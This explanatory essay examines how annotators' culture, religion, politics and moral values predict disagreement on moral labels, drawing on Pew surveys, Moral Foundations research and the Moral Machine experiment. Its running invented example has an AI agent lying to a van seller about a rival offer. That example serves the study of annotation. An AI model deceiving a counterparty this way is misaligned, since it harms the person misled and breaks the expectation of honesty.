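# How annotators' culture, religion, politics and moral values predict disagreement on moral labels

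## What a moral label records and why annotators disagree

A moral label is a recorded judgment that an action or a piece of text is right, wrong, harmful or offensive. AI developers collect these labels to train their systems and to score how ethically the systems behave. The annotators who provide them are usually people doing small paid tasks online, but are sometimes language models. Annotators often disagree, and part of the disagreement is associated with their personal traits. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on the subject, lists political orientation, race, age and moral values among the traits that researchers have linked to labelling. Most datasets nevertheless keep a single label for each item, so anyone who relies on an ethics score has to ask whose view the labels represent.

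### From item to label

To create a label, a dataset's builders give several annotators an item to judge and an instruction on what to decide about it. They then apply a rule that turns the annotators' answers into one label.

In an invented example, a company sends an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to negotiate the price of a used van. The agent falsely tells the seller that another dealer has offered the same model for less. The item to be labeled is the agent's trajectory, the log of its actions, and five annotators are asked, "Did the agent commit an ethical violation?" Three answer yes and two answer no. Under majority vote, the dataset records a violation, just as it would if all five had answered yes.

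That label could easily change with a different sample of annotators. Suppose 60% of a large population would call the lie a violation. If we draw five people from that population at random, there is a 32% chance that most of them will say it is not a violation, even if no one makes a mistake and the recruitment is unbiased.

Five annotators per item is a realistic number. For *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), five people judged each of about 2,200 situations as morally appropriate, morally inappropriate or physically impossible. Each situation paired an image with an action.

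When annotators give scores instead of categories, dataset builders usually average them. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) treat averaging as essentially the same as voting and object that both always drop the less popular opinion. Some groups' opinions are dropped more than others', because the people available for this work are not a representative sample. US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are younger and more often white than the US population. Many projects also don't limit how many items one person may label, so a few prolific workers can supply most of a dataset. Earlier research that Fleisig and colleagues cite found that combined labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators.

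For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. All ten described choosing the annotators as a key decision. Several also believed that some of their items had no single right answer, but picked one anyway because the next step of the project required it.

### Four reasons for a three-to-two split

The two annotators who cleared the van-buying agent may have been careless, perhaps skimming the log and missing that the agent had invented the rival offer. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed such errors on fatigue, or on shortcuts like judging a text by its keywords. Asking annotators for their reasons helps catch such errors. For the driving-and-reading dataset, annotators explained each judgment, another worker checked the explanations, and answers whose explanation made no sense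 were thrown out.

The item may also be unclear. If the log starts halfway through the negotiation, an annotator can't tell whether the agent invented the offer or read about it in an earlier message. More careful reading won't help, since the information isn't there. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Whether a sentence containing the slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and the annotator often sees only the sentence.

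Ambiguous instructions can also cause disagreement. "Ethical violation" might mean a breach of the law, the company's policy, the customs of bargaining or the annotator's own conscience. Five people who share every moral belief could still disagree about which standard to apply.

In the remaining case, all five annotators have read the log properly, agree that the agent lied and understand the question. Three of them think lying to a seller is wrong. The other two think that bluffing about rival offers is part of haggling and wrongs nobody. This disagreement is about values, so retraining the annotators or rewording the question won't resolve it unless the instructions tell them which moral view to apply.

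Harvey and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions and add one more category, annotators from outside the population whose judgment the project is meant to collect, such as a language model answering a question about human preferences. They say the distinctions matter because each problem needs a different fix. They cite research on annotation managers who treated nearly all disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although the task was more likely at fault.

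A difference in values is the only source of disagreement that should follow annotators' culture, religion, politics or moral outlook. There is no obvious reason, for example, why annotators of one religion would be more tired than others. But this expectation can fail. Xu and Jurgens warn that people from different groups can read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A gap between two countries' labels is therefore a reason to look for a moral difference, but not proof of one.

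The most direct count of how much real disagreement is about values comes from *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023). The study used English tweets on covid-19, US elections and Black Lives Matter that five crowdworkers had marked as offensive or not, and a linguist assigned a main cause to each disagreement. Of 1,518 tweets with a three-to-two split, the linguist attributed the disagreement to subjectivity in 996 (66%), ambiguous language in 302, missing information in 218 and carelessness in only 2.

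The two-thirds of disagreement classed as subjective is not all moral, because the category also covered whether a swear word still sounds offensive. The linguist worked from the tweets and had to guess what the annotators were thinking. A second linguist, given a sample of 200, agreed only moderately. About 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause of disagreement, and the scheme had no category for a bad instruction. Carelessness was rare partly because the original project had screened its workers strictly. Similarly, annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, marked most of their disagreements as subjective after correcting errors and setting aside compatible answers. By "subjective" they usually meant that they had interpreted the comment differently.

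A simple way to learn more is to ask the same person to judge the same item again some weeks later. Someone who objects to lying should still object, whereas a slip may not recur. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing this self-agreement with agreement between people, to separate real differences of view from error and ambiguity. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language technology. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, one of the five people judging the van negotiation would probably answer differently next time, which is enough to reverse the label.

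### Agreeing on the facts and not on what to do

The annotations made for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, June 2026) show the gap between factual and moral disagreement unusually clearly. The study tested whether language models treat people less fairly when the models must work out a person's race and gender from a logic puzzle instead of reading them off a label. To prepare the test, three annotators labelled 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students, and must either stay silent or report it. The annotators marked which option was better for the person described, here the bullying friend. They also chose which option to take, once from the dilemma alone and again after reading the consequences of each option.

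To compare the answers, the study used kappa, a measure of how far annotators agree beyond what luck would produce. Luck matters because two people who toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question will agree about half the time. If $P_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agreed and $P_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. One pair of annotators in the study agreed on the choice of action in 65% of the dilemmas. Chance alone would have produced about 50%, so their kappa was 0.15 divided by 0.50, or 0.30. They agreed on who benefits 98% of the time, for a kappa of 0.96. Cohen's kappa, used here, is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more.

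The three annotators agreed far more on which option benefits the described person (Fleiss' kappa 0.92) than on which action to take (0.32, or 0.36 once they had read the consequences).

General carelessness is a poor explanation for the disagreement, since the same people judged the same dilemmas and carelessness would have lowered both figures. Missing information doesn't look like the main cause either, because spelling out the consequences barely raised agreement. The instruction is harder to rule out as a cause. Annotators were asked for their own choice but given no standard for making it, so one may have picked what was right and another what was prudent. Three annotators are also far too few to connect the disagreement with anyone's background.

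Many datasets report Krippendorff's alpha instead of kappa. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and below 0 for agreement worse than chance. Alpha works even when each annotator has labelled only some of the items. It can also count a near miss as a smaller disagreement, so that scores of 1 and 2 on a five-point scale lower alpha less than scores of 1 and 5.

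Neither number is easy to interpret alone. Suppose violations are rare, and two annotators each flag 10% of an agent's trajectories. They would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, and each has missed half of the violations the other flagged. The words used to describe agreement are also inconsistent. Shafiei and colleagues call their 0.32 to 0.36 "moderate", while *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) calls 0.27 on an emotion dataset low and 0.46 on a hate speech dataset "moderate".

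More importantly for moral labels, high agreement isn't evidence that a label is correct. Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption. If all five judges of the van negotiation came from one sales department, alpha could be high because everyone there thinks bluffing is fine.

Asking annotators only factual questions and applying the rule afterwards, to avoid moral disagreement, can produce more violations than asking them whether the rule was broken. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using invented codes for office clothing, school meals, apartment dogs and online comments, with 2,000 images or texts per code. For each item, twenty people said whether the forbidden features were present, such as a short skirt or high sugar content, and twenty others saw the rule and said whether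 the item broke it. The factual questions led to more violations, by an average of under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the people who answered them about the setting did not remove the gap. This suggests that, for the van negotiation, a project that asks "Did the agent say something false?" and counts every yes as a violation will report more misconduct than one that asks whether the agent did wrong.

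### Two ideas about where moral differences come from

Much of the research on annotators' values uses terms from Moral Foundations Theory. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, compare morality with taste, since people everywhere have the same few taste receptors but cultures develop very different cuisines. Their candidate foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). The theory makes four claims: people are born with a first draft of a moral mind, "organized in advance of experience"; culture then edits that draft; moral intuitions come before reasoning; and there are several foundations because human groups have faced several recurring social problems.

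Researchers commonly sort the foundations into two groups. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* explains that care and fairness are called individualising foundations because they centre on the well-being of individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which concern how a group survives and holds together. In the van case, one annotator might give more weight to the fair treatment of the seller, and another to the agent's loyalty to the company that sent it. This is only an illustration, since the theory makes no firm prediction about lies told while haggling.

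Graham and colleagues describe their project as "descriptive, not normative", meaning that it concerns what people treat as moral and leaves open who is right. They also expected their list of moral concerns to change, and in 2023 a team led by Mohammad Atari split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to contribution). *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) describes the current questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which has 36 items covering the resulting six concerns.

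The other idea is that researchers cannot assume a result holds for all humans when the sample comes from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) made this argument and coined the acronym in *The Weirdest People in the World?*. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. They also reviewed comparisons across societies, on subjects from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, and found substantial variation, with WEIRD people often at the extreme. The same concern applies to Moral Foundations Theory, since Wild and colleagues note that few studies have checked its division between individualising and binding values in countries such as Ghana.

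People sometimes cite the WEIRD paper for more than it contains. Henrich and colleagues did not study annotators, and they left personal values out of their review because researchers already expect those to vary. They took no position on what causes the differences between populations, and they expected humans everywhere to share a good deal of basic psychology.

In their published reply *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) accepted the complaint about samples but doubted some of the differences. They suggested that players from different societies may behave differently in economic games because they understand the situation differently, not because of any deep psychological difference. The same could happen with the van. In a market where every buyer invents a rival offer and every seller knows it, annotators may not count the agent's remark as a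 lie, however strongly they object to lying.

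## Which traits divide moral opinion: country, religion, politics, education, age and gender

A project that collects moral labels can ask its annotators only a few questions about themselves, so it should choose those most likely to matter. Public opinion surveys are a good guide because they reach far more kinds of people than an annotator pool usually does. Their results strongly support recording country, religion and politics, as long as the questions on religion and politics collect more detail than a single tick-box. Gaps by education, age and gender are usually smaller, but these traits take almost no effort to record.

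### Country

The main evidence on country comes from the Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026). Pew, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries between January and May 2025. It asked them whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table gives the percentage who chose "morally unacceptable" ("morally wrong" in the US version).

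| Behaviour | Lowest | US | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 5 (Germany, Sweden) | 39 | 96 (Nigeria) | 91 |
| Having an abortion | 5 (Sweden) | 47 | 93 (Indonesia) | 88 |
| Drinking alcohol | 7 (Australia, Sweden) | 16 | 83 (Indonesia) | 76 |
| Using marijuana | 19 (Canada) | 23 | 91 (Indonesia) | 72 |
| Viewing pornography | 20 (Japan) | 52 | 85 (Indonesia, Nigeria) | 65 |
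| Gambling | 27 (Canada) | 29 | 89 (Indonesia) | 62 |
| Getting a divorce | 4 (Sweden) | 23 | 65 (India) | 61 |
| Using contraceptives | 1 (Sweden) | 8 | 48 (India) | 47 |
| Married people having an affair | 53 (France) | 90 | 92 (Indonesia, Turkey) | 39 |

For homosexuality, an annotator's country can almost determine the label. If five Nigerians are chosen at random, the chance that most of them will call it wrong is more than 99.9%. The chance is about 0.1% for five Swedes and about 30% for five Americans, so knowing that annotators are American helps much less in predicting the label. Country divides opinion far less on affairs, which at least half the adults in every country condemn.

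A country can be strict on one moral issue and lenient on another. In Japan, 70% of adults condemn marijuana but only 20% condemn pornography, and in Italy, 71% condemn gambling but only 12% condemn homosexuality. Adding annotators from a "conservative country" would therefore change some labels but not others. Sorting people into WEIRD and non-WEIRD is also too crude. Sweden and Canada are both WEIRD, yet 59% of Swedes object to marijuana, compared with 19% of Canadians.

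Some of the gap between countries may come from the way Pew asked. Interviewers visited people in person in ten countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia, India and Kenya, and phoned them in most of the richer ones. Americans and Australians mostly answered online. People may be less willing to express an unpopular view in person than online. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 91 points, but it could explain a gap of five or ten.

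National opinion also changes over time, sometimes quickly. The share of Kenyans who call divorce wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. In the US, the news outlet Zeale reports that acceptance of birth control in Gallup's annual poll fell from 90% in 2025 to 83% in 2026, and acceptance of having children outside marriage fell from 67% to 58%. A dataset should therefore record when its annotators worked as well as where they live.

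### Religion

Within countries, Pew found that people who call religion very important in their lives were generally more disapproving than others of the behaviours it asked about. Where its samples were large enough to compare religious groups, Christians were often among the most likely to condemn each behaviour. People with no religious affiliation were less likely than others to condemn abortion.

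Treating "Christian" or "Muslim" as one group when pooling annotators from several countries hides large differences in moral opinion. Evans and colleagues found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion morally wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among European Christians, the share ranges from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain. In Brazil and South Africa, most people with no religion say abortion is wrong. An unaffiliated Brazilian is therefore more likely to condemn abortion than a Spanish Christian is, and a project that used these two groups to represent "secular" and "religious" opinion would wrongly conclude that secular people condemn it more.

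Even within one country, the usual religious categories can be too broad. In *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, Evans and Corichi (2026) used the American part of the same research, with extra questions that brought the list to 15 behaviours. They found that 60% of American Protestants call abortion wrong, but the figure is 78% for White evangelical Protestants, 47% for Black Protestants and 39% for White Protestants who are not evangelical. The last group is closer to Americans with no religion (23%) than to White evangelicals. Americans with no religion also differ among themselves, as 11% of atheists call abortion wrong, compared with 30% of people who describe their religion as "nothing in particular".

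The direction of the difference also depends on the question. White evangelicals are the religious group least likely to call the death penalty wrong, at 20%, compared with 46% of Black Protestants and 48% of atheists. On this item, being religious does not predict finding more violations.

Religion alone is a poor basis for recruiting annotators. Ten Muslims and ten Christians from whichever countries are cheapest could show almost any gap in their moral labels, or none. A project where religion matters should recruit within each country, record each person's denomination or branch, and ask how important religion is to them.

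### Education, age and gender

People with less education disapprove more of nearly all of Pew's nine behaviours, sometimes by a wide margin. In Mexico, 70% of adults who did not finish secondary school object to marijuana, compared with 39% of those who did. This matters for annotation because a pool of online workers may contain few less educated people.

Older adults are more likely than younger ones to object to marijuana, pornography, alcohol, homosexuality and gambling. In Germany, for example, 30% of people aged 40 and over call marijuana use wrong, compared with 15% of younger adults. Younger adults are more disapproving on some questions. In some countries they are more likely to condemn affairs, as in Canada, where 85% of adults under 40 do so, compared with 73% of older adults. In the United States, a third of those aged 18 to 29 say it is wrong to be extremely rich, compared with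 a tenth of those aged 65 and over.

Gender gaps are mostly smaller and depend on the topic. Women object more to pornography in nearly every country, by 22 percentage points in South Korea and Spain, and tend to object more to gambling, alcohol and marijuana. Men object more to homosexuality in many countries. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women call it wrong. Men disapprove of abortion slightly more in seven countries, while women disapprove of it more in Indonesia and Kenya.

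All these figures take one trait at a time. Where older people had less schooling and are more religious, the gaps by age, education and religion may partly reflect the same difference. Evans and Corichi split each age group by party and found that the largest age gaps remained, but their size differed by party. The youngest Democrats are 33 points more likely than the oldest to say extreme wealth is wrong (48% against 15%), while the gap among Republicans is only 9 points (14% against 5%). An age effect measured on a mostly Democratic pool would therefore be far too large for a Republican one.

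### Politics

Party divides Americans about as sharply as religion does, but neither party is stricter on every issue. Evans and Corichi, who count independents with the party they lean towards, report that 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats call abortion morally wrong. Republicans are also more likely to call homosexuality (59% to 20%), pornography (65% to 39%) and divorce (33% to 13%) wrong. Democrats are more likely to say this of the death penalty (48% to 20%), spanking children (35% to 12%) and being extremely rich (29% to 7%).

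On average across those seven items, Republicans are only 8 points more disapproving, although the typical gap on a single item is 29 points, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. Researchers who compare only how often left-wing and right-wing annotators report a violation may therefore conclude that politics barely matters, even though the two sides are flagging different things.

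Political parties differ between countries, so Pew's 25-country survey could only sort people by whether they supported their country's governing party. This groups supporters of a left-wing government in Spain with supporters of a right-wing one in Italy. Psychologists have looked for a more general link between politics and the moral foundations introduced in the previous section. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, found in all four of their studies that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. In this account, conservatives also value care, but liberals give much less moral weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

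Much of the later support came from YourMorals.org, a website where visitors fill in morality questionnaires out of interest. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) combined this data (192,870 people) with 89 samples from other sources (33,804 people). The basic pattern held up, but less uniformly than earlier work suggested. Young (2021) summarised the analysis for the British Psychological Society in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* and reported that the YourMorals differences were about twice as large as those in independent samples. Conservative women scored about as high on care as liberal women, so men accounted for the gap on that foundation. Among Black Americans, conservatism had only a very weak link to authority and purity.

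Interest in politics may explain part of this. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas writes that liberals and conservatives differ less when they care less about politics. Among Black and Hispanic Americans with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives showed no difference. People who enjoy debating ethics online would probably split along political lines more than the public does.

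Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, repeated the analysis with 175 samples and 96,851 people from outside the US, covering 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The average results were close to those of Kivikangas and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between each foundation and identifying as conservative or right-wing. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common.

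| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Shared variation | Likely range across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% | −0.41 to 0.12 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% | −0.51 to 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% | 0.08 to 0.63 |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% | 0.06 to 0.61 |

The last column, calculated from the variance between samples that Castilla-Estévez reports, gives the range that should contain about 95% of the true correlations across such samples. The ranges are so wide that politics may predict how much someone values authority fairly well in one population and hardly at all in another. For care, the correlation could be positive or negative. Some of the spread comes from method, because YourMorals samples and the older 30-item questionnaire gave stronger correlations. Some of it looks cultural, since the link between politics and several foundations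 was weaker in countries with more traditional and group-oriented values.

These numbers justify asking annotators about their politics, but not using politics in place of their moral values. Even for authority, where people put themselves on the political scale explains only 15% of the variation in their scores.

The wording of the politics question may matter too. Kivikangas, Lönnqvist and Ravaja asked a representative sample of Finns to place themselves on a liberal-conservative scale and a left-right scale. Conservatism was related to loyalty, authority and purity but had almost no link to care or fairness. Left-right position was related to every moral foundation except purity. Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the two scales across countries, so it is unsettled whether the choice of scale matters. Asking both questions takes a few seconds and avoids having to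 guess which scale to use.

### From private conduct to lying, theft and harm

The Pew surveys mostly cover private conduct, such as divorce, while people judge AI agents on acts such as deceiving a customer, taking data or causing damage. This limits the surveys' use for planning how to label agents' behaviour. Pew also chose its topics because people argue about them. Evans and Corichi explain that they left out acts that nearly everyone would call wrong, such as murder and stealing. The surveys therefore don't measure how much people disagree about morality in general.

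Americans hardly divide over affairs. About 93% of Republicans, 88% of Democrats, 94% of White evangelicals and 84% of atheists call an affair wrong. Of the acts on Pew's list, an affair is the closest to a betrayal with a victim, so this agreement hints that the big American divisions would shrink for acts that wrong somebody else. It is only a hint, because the French and the Americans are 37 points apart on the same question.

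*Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, by Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska, provides better evidence and comes close to testing the van negotiation. It described nine lies told in negotiations between businesses and asked people whether each was morally acceptable or immoral. The participants were about 295 people recruited online from each of Germany, Italy and the US, along with 832 German students. Their judgments depended heavily on what the lie was about. Only 7% of Italians and 7% of Americans objected when a buyer lied about the most he would pay, but 82% of Italians and 79% of Americans called it immoral when a manufacturer falsely claimed that safety rules forbade a feature the buyer wanted. Only 19 of the 1,717 participants condemned all nine lies.

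Judgments of some lies in the middle differed by country. When a seller invented a rival buyer, Americans condemned the lie about as readily as one about how well the machine worked. For Germans in the online sample, the odds of calling the invented buyer immoral were only about a quarter of the odds for the lie about the machine. Participants in all three countries were more forgiving when a *buyer* lied about a competing offer, as the van-buying agent did. The cases differ somewhat, because the buyer in the study lied about how good a real offer was, while the agent made its offer up.

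For lies told in a negotiation, the item seems to matter much more than the annotator's country, at least among three rich Western countries. *When is a lie acceptable?* (Cantarero, Szarota and colleagues, 2017) also found that the details of a lie matter, based on how 1,345 people in Estonia, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden judged stories about lying. Overall, people were most accepting of lies that help someone else in private life and least accepting of selfish lies in private life. Lies at work came in between, and helpful ones were again more acceptable than selfish ones. An agent that lies for its employer is hard to place in this ranking, because annotators could see it as serving someone else or as serving its own side.

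Until someone measures the effect on the actual items, it is safer to assume that the traits in this section predict labels on ordinary business deception much more weakly than they predict opinions on sex and family life. The 47-point gap between the parties on abortion, for example, is no reason to expect a similar gap on a bluff about price.

Cultures differ more on how much it matters whether an act was deliberate. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories someone took another person's bag, poisoned a well, hit a person or broke a food taboo. The act seemed intended in some versions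 and accidental in others, such as picking up the wrong bag by mistake. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Across the ten societies Barrett and colleagues studied, the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale were about five times as high when there were signs of intent. The effect was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The effect differed most between societies in cases of theft, where whether the person had meant to take the bag mattered a great deal in Los Angeles but little or not at all in some of the other societies.

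People in every society also agreed that self-defence and the need to get past someone to put out a fire were strong excuses for hitting a person. They did not excuse an attacker for sincerely believing that the blow was good for the victim. Individuals in the same society differed in overall harshness nearly as much as societies did, with a variance of 0.81 in the statistical model, compared with 1.05 between societies.

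The samples were small, with about 16 people in each society judging deliberate theft and about 16 judging accidental theft. Dan Sperber also criticized the study for "serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses" in his blog post *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. But a later experiment by a team led by McNamara, described in the review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, supports the result from Yasawa. The team compared indigenous Fijians on the island with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans, and found that the indigenous islanders judged accidental harm more harshly than either of the other groups. Two of the three groups live in Fiji, so a questionnaire that recorded only nationality would have missed the difference between them.

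Agent trajectories often contain accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder or emailing a confidential file to the wrong client, and annotators have to decide whether each one is an ethical violation or just a malfunction. The studies of intent suggest that people from different cultures could answer differently even if they all object to theft and harm. Those studies concern human wrongdoers, and annotators may also disagree about whether a program can intend anything. When researchers in the Fijian experiment first drew people's attention to the wrongdoer's thoughts, the indigenous islanders' judgments shifted more than those of the other groups. Telling annotators whether to consider intent might therefore remove some of the cultural difference before anyone has to model it.

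## How to read a cross-country study: the Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) studied how people's judgments about a machine, rather than about divorce or gambling, vary by country. It used an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. The paper reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and sorted 130 countries into three "moral clusters". People in the three clusters mostly want the same things from the car but to different degrees, which only becomes clear once all the results are in the same unit.

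### How the game worked

The website opened in June 2016, and the analysis covers decisions up to December 2017. In every dilemma, a car with failed brakes will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The player sees a picture of each outcome and clicks on the one they think is better. Players can open a written description, but they can't answer "neither" or "it shouldn't matter".

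Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and high or low social status (executives or homeless people, in the main analysis). The thirteenth is completely random. The program also randomly varies three other factors: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the car is choosing between pedestrians or between pedestrians and its own passengers, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Together the nine factors allow about 26 million dilemmas, so a player would almost never see the same one twice.

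Afterwards, players could fill in a survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 people did. The site inferred each player's country from their IP address, so a Nigerian student playing in Berlin would count towards Germany.

### What an effect of 0.49 means

For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in a group's chance of being spared when one attribute changes. For age it is

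$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{young}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Randomisation makes this a fair comparison, because young groups are jaywalking, or in the path of the car, about as often as old groups are.

The AMCE for age was 0.49, which is easy to misread as "about half of people prefer to save the young". Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one and exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The share of dilemmas in which players saved the younger group is therefore

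$$\frac{1 + 0.49}{2} = 0.745$$

or about three in four. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split. The preferences for humans over pets, for more lives over fewer and for the young were the strongest of the nine. The preference for staying on course was one of the weakest, at 0.06, which means that players chose it 53% of the time.

An AMCE doesn't measure how many people hold a preference. It would be the same if every player saved the young in three dilemmas out of four, depending on the circumstances, or if three quarters of players always saved the young and the rest always saved the old. If these players were annotators, they would be much alike in the first case, but in the second, keeping only the majority label would remove a consistent minority view from the dataset.

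The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the designers set against each other, so it can change even if respondents' opinions stay the same. In the article's supplement, Awad and colleagues note that giving equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, would halve the effects for gender, age, fitness, status and species.

### Three clusters of countries

The clusters come from the 130 countries with at least 100 players each. For every country, the researchers calculated the nine AMCEs and converted them to standardised scores, or z-scores:

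$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the country's AMCE, $\mu$ is the average across countries and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much countries vary around that average. A clustering program then started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged similar groups until all the countries were in one tree. The three clusters are the tree's main branches.

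The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries and some places with French influence, including France. Players in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young and people of high status. Players in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for saving both groups, as well as women and the fit. They also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in their preference for saving pedestrians over passengers or people crossing legally.

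Language doesn't explain the pattern, because much the same clusters appeared among players who looked only at the pictures. Awad and colleagues also cut the tree into nine groups and compared them with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their values. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural region in their group, far more than random grouping produced. But the United States and Canada, for example, shared a group with Vietnam and Tunisia. The cluster names are convenient labels for branches of a tree, and a project shouldn't use them to decide which annotators are interchangeable.

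The study also compared countries' preferences with other characteristics of those countries. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how similar two orderings of the same countries are. A rank correlation is 1 when the orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Country measure | Result in the game | Rank correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
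| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing those who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of high status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the US | Difference from US preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

(The 0.49 in the last row has nothing to do with the 0.49 for age.)

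These correlations are moderate and can reflect small differences between countries. In a country one standard deviation higher on rule of law, the effect of legal crossing was only 3.4 percentage points larger. Cultural and geographical distance from the US together explained 18% of the variation in how much countries' preferences differed from American ones.

Some of the correlations may have explanations other than culture. Awad and colleagues point out that wealthy people are probably overrepresented among players, especially in unequal countries. This may be why players in those countries favoured executives. The individualism scores are based largely on surveys of IBM employees.

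### Why countries look different and individuals look alike

The survey, by contrast, seems to show that individual traits have little effect on moral preferences. When Awad and colleagues put age, education, gender, income, politics and religion into one statistical model, every effect was below 0.1, and no trait reversed a preference. For example, men and women both preferred to save women, although women did so more strongly. The researchers concluded that these individual differences were "not essential information for policymakers".

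Men were 6 percentage points less inclined than women to save female characters. The published article gives this gap as "0.06%" and the accepted manuscript gives it as 0.06 of a percentage point, either of which would be negligible. But the supplement describes a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome, where a coefficient of 0.06 is a change in probability of 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Similarly, players one standard deviation more religious were 9 points more likely to save humans over pets.

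The next table converts the approximate range of national AMCEs plotted in the supplement into the share of dilemmas in which players chose the favoured side.

| Favoured side | AMCE across countries | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More characters | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| The young | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| High status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
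| Women | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Staying on course | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

The two most distant of the 130 countries differ by about 15 points in their preference for saving women, and men and women differ by 6. The gap between men and women doesn't look trivial by comparison. Much of the contrast between "strong" country differences and "weak" individual ones comes from reporting them on different scales.

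Averaging accounts for more of it. In two imaginary countries, players save the young in 70% and 80% of dilemmas, which is about as far apart as real countries get. With 10,000 independent decisions from each, the gap would be about 16 times its standard error, so there could be no doubt that the countries differ. Yet country would explain only about 1.3% of the variation in individual choices. The best guess for any single player would be "saves the young" in both countries, so a clear difference between countries can be almost useless for predicting one annotator's label.

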